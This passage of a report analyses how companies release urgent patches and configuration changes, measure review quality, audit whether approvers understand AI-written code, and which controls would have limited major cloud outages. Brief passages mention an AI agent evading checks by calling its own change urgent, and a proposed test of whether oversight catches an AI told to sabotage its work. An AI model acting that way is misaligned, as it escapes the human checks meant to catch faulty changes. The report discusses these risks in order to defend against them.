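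They may be right that the repairs are worth the trouble, since a serious break-in can cost far more than a few hours of downtime. It is less clear whether the surge is temporary. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, which supports the bell curve, but companies keep adding new code, and better models may find flaws that today's models miss. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the Washington Sun that he expected the race between attackers and defenders to continue "as we get more advanced models", Tangermann reports.

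Neither comparison justifies skipping a trial group. A transport department doesn't close every bridge in the city at once, and vaccines go through trials before everyone gets them.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of skipping a stage

How long should a patch stay in its trial group? Suppose a company has 1,000 web servers with a newly disclosed flaw, and a patch is available. All the numbers below are invented:

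- As long as any server lacks the patch, attackers have a 0.2% chance per hour of breaking in. A break-in would cost $10 million, so each hour of waiting has an expected cost of $20,000.
- The patch has a 5% chance of containing a fault that takes servers down. If it went to every server at once, the outage would cost $4 million, so a release with no trial group has an expected cost of $200,000.
- In a trial group of 1% of the servers, the same fault would cost $40,000. The chance that the trial reveals it is 80% after one hour, 90% after four hours and 95% after 24 hours.

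If the trial succeeds, the patch goes to all the other servers. Waiting an hour for the trial costs $20,000. Faults the trial misses add an expected 5% × 20% × $4 million, or $40,000, and faults it catches add 5% × 80% × $40,000, or $1,600. The total expected loss is $61,600.

The last column assumes that engineers have also added a temporary block, such as a firewall rule, that stops 90% of the attacks.

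| Time in trial group | Expected loss from break-ins | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Total | Total with a temporary block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 hour | $20,000 | $41,600 | $61,600 | $43,600 |
| 4 hours | $80,000 | $21,800 | $101,800 | $29,800 |
| 24 hours | $480,000 | $11,900 | $491,900 | $59,900 |

Without the block, waiting one hour is the best of the four options. The first hour reduces the expected loss from a faulty patch by $158,400 and costs $20,000. The next three hours reduce it by another $19,800 and cost $60,000. With the block, each hour of waiting costs only $2,000, so it's worth waiting four hours.

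Now suppose attackers are already using the flaw and have a 5% chance per hour of breaking in. An hour of waiting then costs $500,000, and the company should release the patch at once rather than wait that long. But a ten-minute trial costs only about $83,000, and it is better than no trial if it has more than about a 42% chance of revealing a fault. That chance seems realistic for a patch that might crash servers as soon as they load it, as CrowdStrike's file did, but not for a fault that appears only on a busy Saturday.

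Real operators won't know these numbers, and the example is incomplete. If the trial catches a fault, for instance, the security flaw stays open while engineers correct the patch, though a faulty patch installed on every server would probably have to be removed, which would also reopen the flaw. The result depends mainly on the first minutes of a trial revealing more than the later hours. Many severe faults appear early, so a short trial will often be better than either no trial or the usual full-length one.

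### An emergency route

An organisation should design its emergency route before it needs one, because people under pressure will otherwise invent their own. One possible route has these steps:

1. An on-call engineer declares an emergency for one named flaw and records the reason, such as attacks already under way. The declaration expires after a day unless someone renews it.
2. Engineers put a temporary block in place if they can. They might filter out the attack, turn off the vulnerable feature or cut off access from outside the company.
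3. One person approves the patch instead of the usual two or more. They know the affected system and didn't request the patch.
4. The patch goes to a trial group for a shortened observation period, with the automatic halt switched on.
5. If measurements stay normal, the tools release it to the remaining machines in a few large steps.
6. A second person reviews the change within two working days.

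An AI agent may propose a patch for this route but shouldn't be able to declare the emergency. Otherwise, it could avoid the usual checks by calling any change urgent. Attackers could also send a company a malicious "urgent fix" and hope that nobody looked closely.

A temporary block gives teams more time, but it's also a change and can fail like any other. Cloudflare was putting such a block in place for its customers when its network failed on 5 December. So the block needs to go to a trial group first too, even if only for a few minutes. Sometimes the only effective block is to switch the system off, which is easier to accept for an internal wiki than for a payment system. According to CBS News, the US agencies advised switching off in their PHP warning for anyone who couldn't install the repairs.

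Only the patch should go through emergency approval. Engineers will often find related jobs, such as turning off a testing tool, and those should go through ordinary approval unless the patch can't work without them.

The trial also has to include whatever the full release will do to the machines. Clayton said the NSA's systems didn't come back up properly after patching. If engineers had patched and restarted a few similar machines first, they would probably have seen the problem before it affected the whole network. They could easily have missed it if they had checked only that the patch installed.

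Releasing an urgent patch in stages doesn't have to be slow if the tools make it routine. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it released new versions of the system that runs customers' own programs more than 50 times in seven days, each time in waves that began with non-paying customers. The company's newer system for releasing configuration gradually can also handle the kind of switch involved in the December outage.

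Engineers may also need the emergency logins described in the previous section. Cloudflare calls this "break glass" access, and before the outages only a handful of people had it. The company has since created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Wider access makes repairs faster, but it gives more people a way around the normal controls. The permissions should therefore expire automatically. They should let people use the release tools in an emergency, but not let them switch off the trial group.

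### Limits on simultaneous changes

When 20 urgent patches arrive in the same week, installing them all in one night makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. If each patch independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If engineers then removed all 20 to restore service quickly, they would reopen up to 19 weaknesses that had been successfully repaired.

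Installing the patches one at a time makes it obvious which one caused a fault, but with an hour's trial for each, the last patch waits 20 hours. Groups of five are a reasonable compromise. Four groups take four hours, and each has about a 23% chance of containing a fault. Patches for flaws that attackers are already using should go in the first group. Two patches that change the same program should probably go in different groups, unless one depends on the other.

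Even a patch with no faults can cause trouble, because installing it often takes machines out of service, as Microsoft's deployment did before its November outage. The tools should limit how many machines are out at once, counting those out for any reason, including hardware work. They should also limit how many machines come back at once. After the NSA's network was running again, the agency kept staggering staff arrivals in case the network couldn't handle everyone signing on at the same time.

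A main system and its backup should never be in the same group. The FAA wasn't installing a security patch, but its experience shows the risk. Roda notes that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so it had no independent system to fall back on.

To enforce any of these limits, someone has to know what every team is doing. Cloudflare now requires a company-wide log of changes and has put all its teams on one system for coordinating maintenance. After the December outage, it also imposed the broadest limit, a freeze on all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them. Such a freeze is sensible for new features, but it needs an exception for urgent patches, or it will leave security weaknesses unfixed.

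A company's own limits don't cover its partners. JPMorgan's outage delayed payments for customers of other banks, because those payments had to go through JPMorgan. If several banks patch the same flaw on the same night, a payment may fail at either end. According to The Vanguard USA, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies tell customers before taking systems offline for large patches, but he said the government wasn't pressing them to. Banks could share their patching schedules privately, because publishing them would let attackers see which banks hadn't patched yet.

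### The review afterwards

The later review needs to be thorough because the emergency approver may have had only ten minutes. The second reviewer should read the full change, or the supplier's description if the code isn't available, and check it against the kinds of evidence described earlier. They should also confirm that the patch reached every machine, including any that were switched off that night. If they find a fault, the tools can still reverse the change while the temporary block stays in place.

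Otherwise, the engineers can remove the block, or give it an owner and an end date. A forgotten block may reject legitimate customers months later. The reviewer also closes any emergency permissions and decides whether the patch needed this route. If attackers couldn't have reached the vulnerable system from outside, the next patch for it can probably go through the ordinary stages.

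## Measuring whether the controls work

The review after an emergency patch re-examines one decision. An auditor, regulator or manager who wants to know whether approval works in general has thousands to assess, and the record of each may contain only a name and a time. That record can be the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or approved it without reading it.

### What a team can measure

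A team can calculate most of these measures from its review, release and monitoring tools:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or altered changes | Changes that reviewers refused or sent back, as a share of all they reviewed | It falls when proposals improve, and also when reviewers stop reading |
| Review time per changed line | Time a reviewer spent on the change, divided by the lines added, removed or altered | An open window isn't reading, and one line can need more thought than 500 |
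| Approvals without comment | Approvals with no written remark, as a share of all approvals | Silence can follow careful reading, and anyone can type "looks good" |
| Trial-group share | Releases that waited in a trial group and passed its health checks, as a share of all releases | Teams may leave out configuration and data, which often skip the stages |
| Propagation time | Release until the change is active everywhere | An average hides the one route that takes seconds |
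| Detection time | First harm until someone or something recognises a fault | It leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet |
| Reversal time | Recognition until service is back | A drill on a healthy, quiet network is easier than a real outage |

The review measures work best for comparing similar changes. Raising the online shop's connection limit altered one line but deserved a long review, while 500 lines of reformatted code may need only a minute, so an auditor can learn very little from an average over both. Within one risk class, though, the auditor can look for approvals given too quickly for anyone to have opened the attached evidence.

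Companies that report the share of changes that go through a trial group should also list the changes that skip it. If a company sends 990 code releases through a trial group and 10 configuration changes straight to every server, its share is 99%, but any of those 10 could take down the service. Cloudflare had a similar gap before its outages in late 2025.

The figures should also come from the servers rather than the release plan. In 2020, Azure Active Directory's release plan had five stages, but the release tool sent an update to all of them at once. Health checks can be just as wrong. Computerwoche's *Teams -und Windows-365-Ausfälle* describes a July 2022 failure of the Microsoft service that supplies settings to Teams and other programs. The service's internal status recorded successful deliveries while the settings were faulty.

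Even incident times depend on how they are measured. Cloudflare took 3 or 11 minutes to detect its November 2025 incident, depending on which of its own start times one uses. Drills that time the reversal of a change should include the loss of the usual tools. When a configuration change took Facebook offline in 2021, its remote access and door badges also failed, and engineers had to travel to the data centres, according to the monitoring company IsDown. The outage lasted about six and a half hours. A drill that assumed working logins would have given a much shorter time.

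### The comprehension-audit study

None of these measures shows whether the approver understood the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose asking the approver questions to find out. They also measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects.

Their data cover 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common. They looked for three signs of AI use:

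- markers in the saved edits, such as "Generated with Claude Code"
- pull requests from accounts that belong to coding agents
- branch names that begin with a tool's name, such as "codex/"

By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had at least one of these signs. That is a minimum, because some tools leave no trace. The branch names are the weakest evidence. When Bodkin and colleagues checked a sample with no other sign, they could confirm AI use for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones. Removing the unconfirmed cases only lowers the total from 16.83% to 16.72%. Undetected AI use is the bigger problem, because the "non-AI" group must contain some AI-written code, which makes comparisons between the groups less clear.

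Someone other than the author reviewed near 80% of non-AI pull requests throughout. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap depends on the weighting. In June 2026, counting every pull request equally gives 71.2% for AI-written pull requests and 78.8% for the rest. Weighting each project by its number of regular contributors gives 78.1% and 78.2%.

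The same thing happens with "fleet operators", 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. When every pull request counts equally, the share with a human review fell from about 49% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Weighted by contributors, the share was about 44% in June 2026, much as before, though with a wide margin of error. So the fall seems to come from projects that merge many pull requests for each regular contributor. The weighted share is right for describing a typical contributor's project, but a manager who wants to know how many changes went live unread needs the unweighted count.

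Review comments fell more clearly, from 3.96 per thousand changed lines on non-AI pull requests in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026. The rate for AI-written pull requests was 1.44 by then. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

In their monthly figures, the average number of comments on a reviewed non-AI pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.10 in June 2026. Over the same period, the average size rose from about 366 lines to 603. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from larger pull requests, and the line counts include generated files that nobody is expected to read. Still, it is not reassuring that reviewers wrote fewer comments per pull request as pull requests grew.

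#### How an audit would work

The proposed audits resemble an oral examination. Each covers a "contribution", a single-purpose piece of work that may consist of hundreds of pull requests.

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a falling comment rate. They study its code and history before they tell the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
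3. The auditors ask how the work behaves, why the team built it that way and how it fails. For each important aspect, at least one person must know the answer, and must have known it when the team approved the work.
4. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal.
5. After a failure, the organisation pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures cost the unit its permission to release.

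In an invented example of why the follow-up questions matter, a team lead tells the auditor that his software ignores test runs that stopped early. The auditor asks to see the code that does this and finds that it fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. The error had gone unnoticed even though every pull request was reviewed and every automated check passed.

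If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or about 45 hours each. That is too long for ordinary changes, but auditing a sample from the strictest classes may be practical.

The method still lacks real-world testing, and a pilot that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions. It was also designed for AI research, so an operator of a live service would need different questions. Cloudflare's engineers may have fully understood their November 2025 permission change without knowing about the query that depended on it. An auditor there should ask which programs read the altered data, what happens if a value is missing,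 and how the team would reverse the change at the daily peak.

### Planted faults

A more direct test is to put a known fault in a change and see whether the reviewer finds it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way on short Python functions, each with one bug. One set of bugs broke the rules of a particular field without looking wrong as code. For instance, an aircraft maintenance function called for service only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough.

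Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required and which family of models did the review. A bug that applied a flat tax rate instead of tax brackets was easier to detect because the arithmetic looks suspicious. Each experiment had only five functions, so the results can't give a general detection rate, but they show that the choice of faults can easily determine the score.

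That test did not use a sample of the code AI agents submit. The nearest figures for AI-written code come from the 90 Django patches described earlier, where the best AI reviewer accepted 45% of the incorrect patches. The AI had made those faults itself rather than having them planted, but again no person was reviewing. An organisation that wants a detection rate for its own staff will probably have to measure it.

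It could ask an AI agent to write realistic changes, some with a planted fault, and mix them into the normal queue. Some faults should be visible in the diff and others only in the attached evidence, like the four unrecorded checkout servers. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The release tools must block a planted change even if everyone approves it.

Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%. With so few faults planted, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

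The result also gives a rough estimate of what reviewers miss. If they found 30 real faults in the same period and catch 60% of all faults, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 faults, and they missed about 20. Given the uncertainty in the 60%, the total could be from 37 to 83. The estimate depends on planted faults being as hard to find as real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about.

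Testing can also change the behavior it measures. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. Reviewers who expect planted faults may therefore review more carefully, which is welcome as long as the tests continue.

The other controls need to be tested in the same way. In a January 2026 drill, Microsoft deliberately sent faulty settings to Azure Front Door to see whether the release would stop. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chan and others to test whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage its work.

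### How often a change is the trigger

Control Plane's Cloud Outage Tracker lists major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since 2020. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counts 63 of them, including 19 in 2026, and says that the vast majority began with a change.

That may be right, but other accounts of 2026 give a different impression. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) lists the tracker's three Azure entries for the year up to 10 November: a software or automation fault, a power or cooling failure, and an incident that began when lightning disturbed the power supply to cooling equipment. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling.

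Some of the disagreement is about how to classify causes. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 would not have happened without both a fix from July and heavy load that afternoon. One person could attribute it to a change, another to a software bug and a third to overload.

The choice of outages matters as much. Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026) reports that the monitoring firm ThousandEyes counted 587 network outages in one week of July 2026. IncidentHub, another monitoring firm, counted 4,723 outages, including minor ones, at 86 cloud providers in the first half of the year. Readers can infer little about the causes of small outages from a list of 18 or 19 major ones.

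Research on incident reports has the same difficulties:

- *Failures and Fixes* (2020) examined incidents in two phases and traced ten to a release of code or configuration and three to infrastructure changes or maintenance. That is fewer than half of its incidents. In one, somebody accidentally released year-old configuration. In another, the release itself failed and left the program half installed. A reviewer of the diff could hardly have foreseen either.
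- *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the most common cause in Azure's and Google Cloud's own reports, followed by overload and network problems. It left out AWS, which gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.
- *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013) split 78 explanations into 99 causes, because many outages had more than one. Its shares would look different if it had allowed one cause each.
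- *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public reports from five cloud systems, but 429 of them come from Atlassian, so any overall percentage would largely describe one company.

Changes are clearly a common trigger, and configuration deserves at least as much care as code. A precise percentage would not be very useful. These collections also don't give the risk of a single change, because they don't count harmless changes. Even if Amazon's roughly 150 million deployments a year had caused all 18 of the outages on the tracker by 10 November 2026, the rate would be about one outage per seven million deployments.

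### Which controls would have helped

The table below applies five controls to the main outages from earlier sections and to the AWS outage of October 2025. According to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025), the AWS outage lasted 15 hours and began after an error in internet addressing kept programs from finding DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use. The blog post *What's with all these cloud outages?* attributes the error to a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

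"Prevented" means that customers would probably have noticed nothing, and "limited" means a smaller or shorter outage. All the cells are judgements based on published accounts and on the assumption that the control worked as intended.

| Outage and main cause | Better-informed review | Testing in context | Staged release | Kill switch or rollback | Capacity and partition limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
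| CrowdStrike, July 2024: a rule read a missing value | No clear effect: the mismatch was in the sensor's code | Likely to have prevented: the file crashed machines on loading | Likely to have limited: only a trial group would have crashed | No clear effect: many crashed machines needed repair by hand | No clear effect: separate machines received the same file |
| Google Cloud, June 2025: blank fields crashed new code | Likely to have prevented: a run count of zero was a warning | Likely to have prevented: a test with the blank record would have crashed | Likely to have limited: one region would have received the record first | Likely to have limited: the switch worked in about 40 minutes | Likely to have limited: restarts overloaded the database |
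| AWS, October 2025: a race condition in addressing | No clear effect: the fault depended on timing | No clear effect: a test might never hit that timing | No clear effect: no known release set it off | No clear effect: no known release to reverse | Likely to have limited: too many services relied on one database |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025: settings caused a delayed crash | No clear effect: customers made the changes | Likely to have prevented: if the test outlasted the delay | Likely to have limited: if each stage had waited longer | Likely to have limited: if an older, clean version was ready | Likely to have limited: some services could have run separately |
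| Cloudflare, November 2025: an oversized file stopped servers | No clear effect: the danger was two programs away | Likely to have prevented: if the test rebuilt and loaded the file | Likely to have limited: 1% of servers would have failed first | Likely to have limited: the previous file still worked | No clear effect: every part of the network got the file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025: a kill switch exposed an old defect | No clear effect: the procedure had worked before | Likely to have prevented: requests failed at once | Likely to have limited: few servers would have failed | Likely to have limited: the reversal spread in a minute | No clear effect: load played no part |
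| Microsoft 365, November 2026: a dormant defect met heavy load | No clear effect: the defect needed unusual load | No clear effect: the load required is unknown | No clear effect: the change had passed every stage | No clear effect: the change was too old for normal tools | Likely to have limited: the failure could have stayed in one region |

Hindsight exaggerates the benefit of testing, which looks like the best control here, with five outages prevented. The right test is obvious once everyone knows that a blank field crashed Google's servers, but beforehand an engineer would have had to choose it from thousands of possible tests. The configuration tests by Sun and colleagues also did best when the researchers could edit them with a known failure in mind.

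The staged-release column deserves more confidence because a trial group can expose a fault that nobody predicted. Even so, someone writing that column in October 2025 might not have required each stage to last long enough for a delayed crash to appear. Azure Front Door's stages were too short for that. Cloudflare's claim that it would now catch its November fault at an early stage is believable, but the next fault will be different.

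The review column looks bad partly because the table includes only faults that became public outages. Suppose 100 faulty changes arrive in a year. Reviewers stop 90, the trial group stops nine of the other ten, and the last one causes a public outage. A table built from such outages would show only failures for both controls, although each stopped 90% of the faults that reached it.

The most useful missing data are on near misses. An organisation can record every faulty change that a reviewer, a test or a trial group stopped, and how far the change would have spread. Reviewers will sometimes log a matter of taste as a serious fault, so a second engineer should check a sample by running the rejected changes on a test copy of the system. Companies publish little of this data because they don't have to explain near misses to customers. A regulator could ask for the counts in confidence and compare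 firms, as long as it doesn't penalise firms for reporting many near misses, which would teach them to report fewer.
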